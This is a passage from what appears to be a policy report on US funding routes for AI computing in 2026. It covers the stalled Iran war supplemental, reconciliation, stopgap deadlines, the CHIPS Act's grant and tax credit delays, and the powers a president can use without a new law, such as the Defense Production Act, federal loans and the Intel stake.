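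Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's testimony on 21 July complicates this because it sorted the Pentagon's money into new groups and mentioned "advanced computing" in only one of them (Department of War, *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement*, 2026). The sums show which lines of the June letter probably went into each group.

| Group in Hegseth's testimony | Amount | Lines in the June letter with a matching total |
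|---|---|---|
| Readiness and operations | $21.3 billion | Operations $17.3, readiness $1.7, fuel $1.5, National Guard $0.8 |
| Munitions | $21.0 billion | Munitions $21.0 |
| Operational and security support | $13.3 billion | Classified programs $12.1, administration priorities $1.2 |
| Drones, space, advanced computing, cyber defense | $11.6 billion | Cybersecurity and autonomy $5.1, space systems $4.0, drones $2.4 |

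If this matching is right, the advanced computing was in the $5.1 billion line for cybersecurity and autonomy, which is too small for the whole $9 billion chip request. The administration might have split the request between that line and the classified one, or left some or all of it out and asked for it later in the classified part of the 2027 budget. The smaller classified items for the FBI, the Treasury and three other departments total only about $0.2 billion, so the chip money was not in them.

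Outsiders often cannot trace intelligence money. The Congressional Research Service counted $89.9 billion for classified programs in the Pentagon's 2025 request, more than a tenth of the total, and some of the Pentagon's budget passes through to other agencies. Software funding is clearer, and Lackey found no dedicated money in the supplemental for the AI software that two presidential directives earlier that month had ordered the military to adopt.

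It is also unknown whether Congress has provided the $9 billion. It probably had not by 3 December, because it had passed neither the supplemental nor a full-year defense budget for 2027. A stopgap law could include a classified exception, but no public evidence suggests that one does.

### Reconciliation and the $1.5 trillion defense request

Republicans controlled both chambers but lacked the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate on the supplemental. The Congressional Research Service had noted in June that Congress could instead put the money into a reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority. House Republicans tried that in July.

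Reconciliation starts with a budget resolution, which both chambers must adopt but the president does not sign. The resolution instructs committees to write legislation within set totals. Senators can offer unlimited amendments, usually in a session that lasts all night, and can strike provisions that have little to do with the budget. The committees then draft the bill, and each chamber votes again. In 2025 the process took a little over four months, from the House's first budget resolution to Trump's signature. For defense money, the Armed Services Committees write the details instead of the Appropriations Committees, which normally control spending.

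The administration had relied heavily on this procedure. Its $1.5 trillion defense request for 2027 put $1.15 trillion in the ordinary budget and $350 billion, including the AI Arsenal, in a reconciliation package. The package also had money for two satellite networks, one to track aircraft and one to carry military data. The June supplemental included $4 billion for the same networks, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump's budget supplemental would secure billions for munitions, emerging defense tech*. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, criticized the administration for "splitting pots of money" between supplementals, stopgap laws and a reconciliation effort that he called doomed. Still, a program is more likely to be funded if its money could come from either of two bills.

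On 22 July the House voted 216 to 214 to adopt a $95 billion budget resolution. The Associated Press' *House Republicans adopt $95 billion package for the Iran war* (2026) lists $60 billion for the Pentagon, $13 billion for other national security needs, $12 billion for farmers and $10 billion for changes to voting law. Jodey Arrington, the chairman of the House Budget Committee, described the contents as "just bullets and bombs to finish the job". The Pentagon's share was about a sixth of the $350 billion, and the Arsenal alone would have taken more than three-quarters of that share.

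Some conservatives disliked the resolution because it had no spending cuts to offset the cost. Senators were reluctant to sit through a night of difficult amendments in an election year and did not take it up before the elections. The House had also passed more than $1 trillion in ordinary Pentagon funding on the same day as the resolution (McDaniel, 2026, *House passes Pentagon funding bill and a blueprint to unlock new dollars*). Both the ordinary defense budget and the reconciliation bill were still pending on 28 October, when CSIS published *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026).

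The November elections then left little chance of using this route. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 254 of the 435 House seats. *Lame-Duck Congress Faces a Shutdown Deadline* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that the hard-line conservative Freedom Caucus urged Republicans to pass a reconciliation bill with money for "defense modernization" before January. It adds that the session was probably too short for the group's list of demands. From January, Republicans can no longer start a reconciliation bill and Trump still has his veto, so large new sums for AI will need support from both parties.

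### Stopgap funding and the December deadline

While the larger bills stalled, Congress quickly passed a continuing resolution to keep agencies open. Senate leaders reached a deal on 2 August (ABC News, *Senate leaders reach funding deal to avoid shutdown during campaign season*, 2026), and the Senate passed the measure six days later (Carter, *John Thune advances Senate Government Funding Bill by 90-6*, 2026). The resolution runs until 11 December.

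A stopgap funding bill passes easily because it leaves almost every spending decision for later. But it usually bars the Pentagon from starting new programs, raising production rates or signing new multi-year purchase contracts. An agency can keep paying for the AI services it already buys, but without an exception it generally cannot begin a new computing center, even if it has money to spare. Hegseth asked that the supplemental include permission to start new weapons programs, because the money alone would not have been enough.

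The fiscal year now normally starts under a stopgap funding law, known as a continuing resolution. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon went through two funding lapses and one continuing resolution before it got a full budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*. If an AI emergency came in the autumn, the government would probably be operating under a continuing resolution, and every new program would need an exception.

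In late November the war again complicated government funding. *Iran war funding fight raises threat of December government shutdown* (Reed, 2026) reports that Democrats debated using the next stopgap to cut off money for the war. Senators Tammy Duckworth and Tim Kaine then led work on a compromise. Democrats would support billions of dollars to refill weapons stocks, but new money could not pay for offensive operations against Iran unless Congress authorized them. *Dems Prepare Government Funding Plan That Restricts Iran War* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate Majority Leader John Thune hoped for a deal. Rosa DeLauro, who is expected to lead the House Appropriations Committee from January, wanted another stopgap until mid-March, which would leave the government without full-year budgets for nearly half of fiscal 2027.

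On 3 December Thune took the first procedural step toward a bill that would combine the stopgap with the yearly defense policy act and a farm bill. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that negotiators had not agreed on a full-year defense budget and that nobody knew whether Trump or House Republicans would accept limits on the war. Todd Harrison, a defense budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, put the chance that Congress would approve the full $1.15 trillion at "zero".

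More than eight months had passed since the Pentagon first asked the White House for war money, and more than five since the formal request. The Treasury could easily have borrowed the $9 billion requested for the chips. The federal deficit in October 2026 was $409 billion, or about $13 billion a day. If the chip money was in the supplemental, a dispute over the war, which had little to do with the chips, was holding it up. Attaching AI money to an urgent bill gets the money approved faster when the bill is popular, but delays it if the bill stalls.

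### Public opinion on AI and data centers

A separate request for AI would have faced a different difficulty, public concern that AI was developing too fast. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the polling center AP-NORC reported that 64% of American adults held that view in October, including majorities of both parties. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly.

The next month, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) lists Harwood, North Dakota, as the only place where the industry won. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

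Neither result measures support for public spending on AI. The poll asked about the pace of development, and someone who finds it too fast could still want the NSA to have good chips or public money to go to safety research. The ballot measures concerned construction near people's homes, and places that vote on such measures probably already have organized opposition. But a member of Congress who votes for a large AI program has to defend it to these voters. Nvidia, which would supply many of the chips, has also drawn criticism in Congress. At a hearing on 3 December, senators from both parties attacked its chief executive, Jensen Huang, over risks to national security.

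Security spending can avoid some of this opposition. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) approved its yearly intelligence bill by 14 votes to 3 on 21 May, the same month as the chip request. Mark Warner, the committee's leading Democrat, said the bill would increase both support for and oversight of the agencies' use of AI. In July the House Intelligence Committee (2026) went further and backed "significantly increasing funding" for intelligence agencies to use the most advanced AI models. Secret programs also attract less local opposition, since most voters never learn what they cost or where the machines are.

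These bills, however, only set policy and authorize levels of spending. The agencies cannot commit any money until Congress appropriates it. The exact amounts are in a classified annex. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* puts the public total for the main intelligence budget at $81.9 billion in the 2027 request, so the chips would cost about 11% of a year's budget. Members of these committees also see secret evidence and work closely with the agencies, so their votes are weak evidence of how the rest of Congress would treat a much larger program.

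In July, Hegseth warned the Senate Appropriations Committee that rivals would outpace the United States without more investment in computing, AI and space. By December, senators of both parties were close to agreeing on more money for the Pentagon, but they singled out munitions as the need.

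## The CHIPS Act and the delay between law and payment

After the CHIPS Act became law in August 2022, companies building chip factories in the United States waited 28 months for the first large payments. Households got their first CARES Act money in two weeks. The CHIPS Act created an industrial policy fund, which is public money set aside to give firms in a chosen industry grants or loans, or to buy shares in them. A government that wanted private companies to expand AI computing quickly would probably set up a similar fund. The law was also close in size to the Pentagon's proposed AI Arsenal, at $52.7 billion, or about 0.2% of GDP in 2022.

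### From the first bills to the first payments

Lawmakers introduced the first CHIPS bills in June 2020. The yearly defense policy law of 1 January 2021 adopted their main provisions and authorized the grant program but provided no money. The Senate passed a bill with the money in June 2021, but the two chambers took more than a year to agree on a final text. President Biden signed it on 9 August 2022. As Sargent, Sutter and Singh (2023) explain in *Frequently Asked Questions*, Congress appropriated $52.7 billion as emergency money, including $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research.

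The Commerce Department, which ran the program, called for applications on 28 February 2023, according to its inspector general's *Commerce CHIPS Act Programs* (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) lists the preliminary and final awards. Intel received $1.1 billion at the end of 2024 and another $1.1 billion in January 2025, according to Tech Edition's *Intel secures US$2.2 billion in federal grants for chip production* (2025).

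| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First bills | June 2020 | |
| Authorization, without money | 1 January 2021 | 7 |
| Appropriation | 9 August 2022 | 19 |
| Call for applications | 28 February 2023 | 7 |
| First preliminary terms (BAE Systems) | 11 December 2023 | 9 |
| First final factory award (Polar Semiconductor) | 24 September 2024 | 9 |
| First large payments | End of 2024 | 3 |

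The Commerce Department announced 18 of the first 19 factory awards, worth more than $30 billion, between 15 November 2024 and 17 January 2025, after Donald Trump had won the election and before he took office. BAE Systems, the first company to get preliminary terms, waited more than eleven months for a final award, while Corning waited ten weeks. Officials had more practice by the time they negotiated with Corning, and both sides had a reason to finish before a new administration could change the terms.

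### What filled the 28 months

The program had no staff when the law passed, although Congress had authorized it 19 months earlier. Mike Schmidt, its first employee, started in September 2022. In Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, Schmidt and two other founders of the office, Todd Fisher and Sara Myers, describe having to invent every procedure. They had unusual advantages, including $780 million for running costs and special permission to hire quickly. They still needed six months to publish the call for applications. They spent about half of that time settling comments from other agencies, such as NASA's request that the text say the program would also fund factories in space.

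The office then had to wait for companies to apply. Intel sent its last application in September 2023, more than six months after the call. Commerce OIG reports that companies submitted 692 statements of interest. They also submitted 103 full applications, from which officials chose 40 projects, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025).

Fisher said that agreeing on the amount, the payment schedule and the milestones took by far the longest. The makers of the most advanced chips asked for about $75 billion and got about $25 billion. For each project, the office estimated how much public money would raise the return to the level the company required, then bargained from that figure. It sent Intel a first draft around Thanksgiving 2023 and announced preliminary terms in March 2024. The final award came eight months later.

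Fisher and Schmidt had expected the final contracts to be easier. But companies objected to the government's usual terms, which gave it wide discretion to stop payments or demand money back. Schmidt spent days at the headquarters of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC working through these clauses. When he asked how the contract compared with Japan's, TSMC's lawyer replied that the company had no contract with Japan and just submitted evidence of its investment and got the money. Schmidt thought this probably understated the complexity of the Japanese system.

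The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931, which requires contractors on federally funded construction to pay local prevailing wages, also caused trouble. The office had encouraged companies to start building before they had an award, so some of them later had to check what contractors had paid perhaps 20,000 workers who had already left the site. Critics focused more on a requirement that large applicants plan for childcare, but Schmidt recalled spending about 30 minutes on childcare in hundreds of hours of negotiation.

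After a contract is signed, Commerce pays a company only after the company proves that it has reached a milestone, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or starting production. A company that misses the final due date for a milestone loses that payment. If it misses a later deadline for the whole project, the government can demand back the money it has already paid.

GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026) found that Commerce had paid $13.1 billion by April 2026, 42% of the $31.2 billion it had awarded. Intel, whose milestones Commerce had dropped, received $7.9 billion of the money paid. Nearly four years after the law passed, the other companies had received about $5.2 billion, or 22%, of their $23.3 billion in awards.

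### Later changes to the program

Environmental review could have delayed the factories for years. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and a large federal grant can bring a private factory under that rule. The most detailed kind of study took an average of 4.5 years between 2013 and 2018, according to CSIS's *Implementing CHIPS*. Stars and Stripes reported in December 2023 that a review could force a long halt at sites where construction had already begun.

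Congress then exempted many CHIPS projects from environmental review. Biden signed the exemption on 2 October 2024, when only one factory award was final (MacGillivray, *When Green and Growth Compete*). Micron still needed a review in New York because it planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetland, and it did not start the project until January 2026.

Congress has since passed a wider permitting law. Senators introduced it on 30 September 2026, and it deals mainly with electricity and energy projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). It went to the president on 1 December, as Washington (2026) reports in *Final Passage of BAAJA is a Major Win for American Economic Competitiveness*. The law could help AI data centers more than the CHIPS exemption did, because many are waiting for power.

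Intel got its money sooner because the Commerce Department removed the company's remaining milestones in August 2025 in exchange for shares. The department declared the projects complete because Intel had already spent enough on eligible costs, and it released the rest of the grant. Six months earlier, Intel had postponed the opening of its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, and in July it had warned that it might cancel the factory if it found no more customers. The government can therefore pay this kind of grant quickly if it stops requiring a working factory first.

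The research part of the program slowed down. The Trump administration cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion that Congress had appropriated, including $7.4 billion for a nonprofit that was to run a national research center. Commerce said that the previous administration had set up the nonprofit illegally. By mid-July 2026 the department had spent only about 5% of the research money, and GAO estimated that the program had lost at least two years of planning because of the change. Signed contracts did protect the factory grants. President Trump had urged Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act, but the Congressional Research Service found no factory award that the government had publicly withdrawn or reduced.

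### The tax credit

The CHIPS Act also gave chipmakers a tax credit worth 25% of their spending on factories and equipment, which Congress raised to 35% in July 2025. A company calculates each year's credit from the cost of the property it puts into service that year, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 26, Internal Revenue Code*. The credit is refundable, so a company can collect it even if it owes no tax. Officials do not choose the projects or negotiate the amount.

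Texas Instruments (2024) announced a grant agreement for up to $1.6 billion on 20 December 2024 and expected another $6 billion to $8 billion from the credit. According to the company's accounts, the credit had already cut its tax bill by $588 million that year, but by nothing in 2023. This money did not arrive immediately either, because a company has to put equipment into service before it can claim, and the government published its final rules only on 23 October 2024, according to GAO's *Department of the Treasury, Internal Revenue Service*. The credit's larger advantage was that a company could include it in its plans from the day Biden signed the law, while a grant applicant had to wait two years to learn the amount.

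For most companies, the credit was also larger than the grants. Micron expected about $11.3 billion in credits for two New York factories, compared with $6.1 billion in grants for those factories and another plant, according to Accounting Today's *U.S. extends 25% chip tax credit*.

Congress did not know how much it was committing. According to CRFB's *CBO Estimates "Chips-Plus" Bill Would Cost $79 billion*, the Congressional Budget Office expected the credit to cost $24.3 billion. A later estimate from the Peterson Institute, an economics research center, put the cost above $85 billion even at the original 25% rate, more than twice the size of the whole factory grant fund. A similar credit for AI data centers would spare the government from running a grant program, but the companies' building plans would determine how much the government had to borrow.

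The existing credit covers only factories whose construction starts by 31 December 2026. Two senators introduced a bill on 19 November to extend it for five years. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the Cato Institute, Michel (2026) argues that Congress should let the credit expire because it subsidizes data centers and the expansion of AI.

### Was the delay waste or protection?

The delay held up some factories. Samsung postponed full production in Texas from 2024 to 2025, reportedly while pressing Washington for its grant. TSMC cited uncertainty about funding when it delayed its second Arizona factory by at least a year. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a research institute that favors industrial subsidies, criticized early on how the office worked. Its paper *The CHIPS Program Office Needs to Think Like Economic Developers, Not Bankers* (2024) argued that officials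 should behave less like bankers and more like regional developers trying to attract a company.

Some factories were also late because of problems that faster grant payments would not have solved. TSMC blamed a shortage of skilled installers for a delay at its first Arizona plant, and it later brought the second one forward because customers wanted more AI chips. After signing its grant contract, Intel delayed its Ohio plant for lack of demand.

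The slow process arguably saved public money. Officials cut the largest requests by two-thirds, or $50 billion, but companies probably asked for more than they needed, so the real saving was smaller. GAO found that the typical award covered 14.2% of a project's expected cost, leaving the company to find the rest. In 27 of the 40 projects, the company also agreed to share profits above a set level with the government. Tying payments to milestones also protected the government, which could otherwise have paid for the Ohio factory years before the factory produced a chip.

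Companies had announced more than 160 projects worth over $825 billion by November 2026, according to *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력* (박, 2026). That is about 21 times the factory grant fund, but it counts plans, some of which companies will delay or cancel, and AI demand would have brought some of the investment anyway.

Opponents said from the start that companies would have built factories without the money. House Ways and Means Republicans (2022) listed four factories, worth $69 billion, that Intel, Samsung and TSMC had announced before the law passed. But some firms may have made early plans because they expected a subsidy. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which found that chip companies began hiring in expectation of the money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed its bill.

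Most of the avoidable delay came before the contracts. Congress could have funded a small office when it authorized the program in January 2021. That office could have had staff and a draft call for applications ready by August 2022. Milestones caused less delay than the payment figures suggest, because large companies can finance construction while they wait for payment. A government planning for an AI emergency could set up the office in advance and keep the milestones.

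### The Senate's $32 billion plan for AI research

In May 2024 Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, who had helped design the CHIPS Act, tried to repeat it for AI. Schumer, another Democrat and two Republicans proposed emergency appropriations to raise non-defense AI research spending to at least $32 billion a year, as Ambrose (2024) reports in *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge*. The figure came from the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body that had estimated such spending at $1 billion in fiscal 2020 and recommended doubling it every year for five years.

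Agencies' annual spending had reached about $3 billion by fiscal 2023, so the senators were proposing roughly a tenfold increase, to about 0.1% of GDP. They wanted emergency money because spending caps made an ordinary increase very difficult. Schumer expected defense to need a similar amount on top of that.

Congress did not provide the money for the senators' plan. It funded fiscal 2025 through a full-year continuing resolution. The 2025 reconciliation law gave the Department of Energy $150 million to prepare scientific data for AI models, less than half a percent of the plan's funding for one year. Congress does not fund AI research through a single budget line, so the totals depend on what agencies count, but the president's request for fiscal 2026 was $2.8 billion, slightly less than agencies spent in 2023.

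The CHIPS Act's supporters needed more than two years to turn their first bills into an appropriation, even though they could point to carmakers that had cut production for lack of chips. Schumer's group had no comparable shortage to show voters. If Congress had agreed, though, the money could have moved faster than the chip grants did. The National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy already had staff and procedures for awarding research grants, and many of those grants do not require building a factory.

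## What a US president can commit without a new law

Without a new law, a president can direct money and private production toward AI only by using what Congress has already approved or someone else's money. These routes add up to well over a trillion dollars on paper. Most of that could pay for power plants, mines and projects abroad, but very little could go directly to AI computing.

### The Antideficiency Act

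Only Congress can appropriate money, and the Antideficiency Act applies that rule to individual officials. GAO explains that they may not commit more than an appropriation holds or sign a contract before the appropriation exists. They also can't accept voluntary services, except in emergencies that threaten life or property. A cloud company therefore can't do military work on credit and bill the government after Congress votes.

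An agency can suspend or dismiss an official who breaks these rules. The statute, reproduced in PEER's *Antideficiency Act Penalties* (2019), also carries a criminal penalty, but no one is known to have been convicted under it. During the October 2025 government shutdown, President Trump had the Pentagon pay troops from about $8 billion in unspent research money, although many budget lawyers thought this was illegal.

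A large AI program would be harder to run that way, because suppliers and their banks know that a contract without an appropriation may be unenforceable. The administration still goes to Congress for new production money. *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 the administration asked Congress to include exceptions for 22 Pentagon programs in the next stopgap law. One was $5 billion for Golden Dome, which the White House said could not otherwise continue production begun under the 2025 reconciliation law.

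Reprogramming is the simplest way around a new appropriation, and these are the main others:

| Route | Legal basis | Ceiling in late 2026 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority orders | Defense Production Act, Title I | What the buyer can already pay | Days |
| Purchases and loans for industry | Defense Production Act, Title III | Money in a dedicated fund | About a year in the latest case |
| Emergency military construction | Title 10, section 2808 | $100 million if all projects are in the US | Over six months in 2019 |
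| Energy Department loans | Energy Policy Act of 2005 | About $289 billion | Months to years |
| Office of Strategic Capital loans | Title 10, section 149 | At least $100 billion on paper | Months |
| Development Finance Corporation | BUILD Act of 2018 | $205 billion, mainly abroad | Months |
| Federal Reserve emergency lending | Federal Reserve Act, section 13(3) | No fixed limit | Days |
| Trade-deal investments | Agreements with Japan and South Korea | $900 billion pledged | Seven months to the first Japanese projects |

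### Priority orders

The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, gives the president wide powers over private industry. Title I lets the government make companies accept its contracts and fill them before anyone else's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

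Suppose the NSA has $1 billion for chips, but Nvidia has already sold everything it will make for a year. A priority order would move the NSA to the front of the queue, and a commercial customer would wait longer. The NSA would still pay the $1 billion. A priority order could not have replaced the $9 billion chip request of May 2026, because the intelligence agencies lacked both the money and the buildings.

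Priority orders also do little to increase supply. Nvidia has to obey one, but TSMC makes most of its advanced chips in Taiwan, where American law does not apply. The orders might help more with transformers and cooling equipment made in American factories. Because Title I covers services as well as materials, a president could probably use it to claim cloud computing too. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its AI model on the department's terms, but then designated the company a supply chain threat instead.

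The power to issue these orders is temporary. Congress has renewed the act at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not sign new priority contracts. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, by the law firm Haynes Boone, advised that agencies could arguably still place orders under existing priority contracts.

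Congress has since extended the act for short periods. The defense policy law of December 2025 moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). The stopgap bill released in August, which includes the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved it again to 11 December. The House passed the stopgap 370–48 and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. So in early December, the president's main emergency power over industry was days from expiring.

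A House bill, which the Financial Services Committee approved 41–0 in April, would renew the act for five years but allow priority orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president who wanted chips for a race with China would have to declare an emergency first.

### Purchases and loans under the same act

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president give companies loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand production. Unlike priority orders, these need money in the act's fund, which may carry over only $750 million in uncommitted money from year to year, so a president can't build up a large reserve for an emergency. Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the act since fiscal 2020, including $10 billion in a 2021 pandemic law. The Pentagon asked for $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027,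 including large sums for chemicals, minerals and missiles.

Purchases and subsidies to address a single industrial shortage normally require an act of Congress if they total more than $50 million. The president can waive this requirement during a national emergency, and Trump declared one over energy in January 2025.

The 2025 reconciliation law provided $1 billion for use under the Defense Production Act, available until 30 September 2027. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million for 13 coal power plants, $75 million for a coal export terminal, $50 million for power lines and $42 million for a gas pipeline. The administration announced several of the projects alongside Republicans in close election races. In October Trump added $150 million for gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the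 Defense Production Act* (2026).

These projects come to about $740 million, a thousandth of what the four largest technology spenders planned to invest in 2026. They were also slow. Congress provided the money in July 2025, but Trump did not give the energy secretary authority to use it until March 2026, and the coal announcements came around June. The administration could have sped up its own part, which did not require a vote in Congress.

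### The June 2026 order on munitions

On 11 June 2026 Trump used the Defense Production Act to help rebuild weapons stocks drained by the Iran war. His order lets the defense secretary arrange voluntary agreements among companies under section 708 of the act, but it contains no money and no priority orders (Federal Register, 2026). DefenseScoop described the move as a way to bolster production, and officials told The Washington Times (2026) that arms makers could work together in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid.

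The government still needed money to buy the missiles, and that money was in the supplemental request that stalled in Congress.

Section 708 could matter more for AI than for missiles, because rival companies that pooled their computing power, as in Berg and Ho's national project, would risk antitrust lawsuits. An agreement under that section could protect them at almost no public cost, but the companies would have to volunteer and the attorney general would have to approve it.

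### Emergency powers and the border wall

Declaring a national emergency lets the president use more than 100 special powers that Congress has written into other laws. A few of these powers let officials use existing appropriations for new purposes, but the declaration creates no new money.

In early 2019 Trump asked Congress for $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border. After a 35-day government shutdown, Congress gave $1.375 billion. Trump signed the bill on 15 February and declared a national emergency the same day. The declaration activated section 2808 of Title 10, which lets the defense secretary spend uncommitted military construction money on projects that support the armed forces in an emergency. On 3 September Defense Secretary Mark Esper took $3.6 billion for the wall from 127 projects, including schools for military families. The Pentagon also reprogrammed $6.3 billion for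 the border in 2019 and 2020.

States, environmental groups and a Texas county sued within days of the declaration. In March 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House could not override the veto. Lower courts ruled against the transfers, but higher courts mostly let spending continue during the appeals. Construction moved faster than the appeals, so the rulings did not stop most of the spending. Builders were still at work when President Biden halted construction in January 2021.

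Congress responded in the defense policy law of January 2021 by capping section 2808 at $500 million for each emergency, or $100 million if all the projects are in the United States. Trump had objected to the cap when he vetoed the bill, and Congress overrode him. A president could still build a modest facility for classified computing on a military base under that limit. Even the $3.6 billion from 2019 would have covered less than a tenth of the proposed AI Arsenal.

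### How $600 million can support a $10 billion loan

Federal loans offer much larger sums. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, Congress must appropriate only what a loan is likely to cost the government over its life. The Treasury borrows the rest without a further appropriation, because officials expect the loan's recipient to repay it.

Take a $10 billion loan for a power plant, due in one payment after five years. The Treasury borrows at 4% a year and charges the company the same, so the company will owe:

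$10 billion × 1.04⁵ = $12.17 billion

Officials think there is a 10% chance that the company defaults, in which case the government would recover 40% of the debt. On average they expect to collect 94% of what is due (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4), or $11.44 billion. To express this in today's money, they divide by 1.04⁵ and get $9.4 billion. The loan's budget cost is the $600 million difference between that and the $10 billion lent, and Congress needs to appropriate only the $600 million.

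Charging more interest reduces the cost further. At 5%, the company would owe $12.76 billion, and the cost would be about $140 million by the same calculation. Each dollar appropriated would then support about $72 of lending, compared with about $17 at 4%.

The estimated cost depends heavily on the assumed chance of default. If the true chance is 30%, the 5% loan costs $1.4 billion, ten times the first estimate. Officials revise their estimates every year, and the law automatically funds any increase without another vote in Congress. An administration in a hurry could therefore lend far more by being optimistic about its borrowers. Whatever the estimate, the Treasury has to borrow the whole $10 billion, which adds to the debt ratio while the loan is outstanding.

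### The three federal lenders

The Energy Department has the most useful lending power for AI. In 2022 Congress gave it $5 billion to support up to $250 billion in loans for existing energy sites. The 2025 reconciliation law added $1 billion, extended the program to 2028 and opened it to most projects that increase the supply or reliability of energy. The department puts its total loan authority at about $289 billion, or 0.9% of GDP.

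In November 2025 the Department of Energy lent $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy for its data centers. In February 2026 it announced $26.5 billion in loans to two utilities in Georgia and Alabama. Loans like these could relieve the electricity shortage that is delaying many data centers, but new power plants take years to build, and the department can't use the loans to buy chips.

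The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lends to companies that make materials and technology for defense. The 2025 law gave it $500 million to support up to $100 billion in loans for critical minerals and related industries. The office could reach that ceiling only if officials estimated the average cost at 0.5% of the loan amount or less. At the 6% in the first example above, the $500 million would support about $8 billion in loans. The office's early loans included $150 million for the rare earth company MP Materials and $620 million for the magnet maker Vulcan Elements.

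The International Development Finance Corporation invests mainly in poorer countries. In December 2025 Congress raised its investment limit from $60 billion to $205 billion. It could finance data centers or mines abroad, but it can lend in the United States only under the Defense Production Act. In 2020 it announced a possible $765 million loan under that act for the photography company Kodak to make drug ingredients, then suspended the plan within two weeks over questions about trading in Kodak's shares.

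All three lenders also have to find borrowers who want the money. The largest technology companies can borrow cheaply without federal conditions. Smaller data center companies and AI developers would gain more, but their loans are riskier, so they use up more of the appropriation. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a federal guarantee could lower the cost of financing chips. She withdrew the suggestion after criticism, and David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

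### Federal Reserve emergency lending

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, can create the money it lends and needs no appropriation. Section 13(3) of its founding law lets it lend to companies outside the banking system in "unusual and exigent circumstances". It used this power in September 2008 to offer the insurer AIG $85 billion, a day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

Congress restricted the Federal Reserve's emergency lending power in 2010. The Fed now has to open each program to a broad group of borrowers, which rules out a program designed for OpenAI alone. It also has to get the treasury secretary's approval, take enough security to protect taxpayers, and turn away companies that are insolvent or can get adequate credit elsewhere.

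In March 2020 the Federal Reserve promised to buy corporate debt, and in April it set the limit at $750 billion. It bought only about $14 billion, because the promise calmed investors and companies could borrow privately again. If lenders panicked about AI debt and data center builders lost their financing, a similar promise could restore private lending and keep existing projects going. But the Federal Reserve could hardly use this power to start a national AI program while companies can borrow hundreds of billions of dollars from private lenders. The president also can't order it to lend, since the decision normally takes the votes of five of its governors.

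### The Intel stake

On 22 August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel without a vote in Congress. Two weeks earlier Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, and Tan then met him at the White House.

The government received 433.3 million new Intel shares at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was CHIPS Act grant money that Intel had been awarded but not yet received, and $3.2 billion came from a related program to make secure chips for the military. The government also received the right to buy another 5% of the company if Intel gives up majority control of its factories. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

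The legal argument for the deal was that Congress had already appropriated the money for projects like Intel's. Critics replied that the CHIPS Act does not plainly authorize the government to buy shares. The deal was fast because years of legislation and grant negotiations had come first. A president could do the same only with other grants that companies are still waiting for, and the Intel deal left less of that money.

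By July 2026 the stake was worth about five times what the government had paid, according to Wilkins and Tucker's *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (2026). That makes the stake worth about $45 billion, close to the whole AI Arsenal request. But the president can't simply sell the shares and buy computers with the money. Unless a law provides otherwise, officials must deposit money they receive for the government in the Treasury, and Congress must appropriate it before anyone can spend it.

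The deal gave Intel its money sooner, but no more public money than the government had already promised.

### The Japanese and South Korean pledges

In 2025 Trump used tariffs to obtain investment pledges of $550 billion from Japan and $350 billion from South Korea, together equal to 2.7% of US GDP. The money goes into American projects through special-purpose companies and does not enter the Treasury, so Congress does not have to appropriate it.

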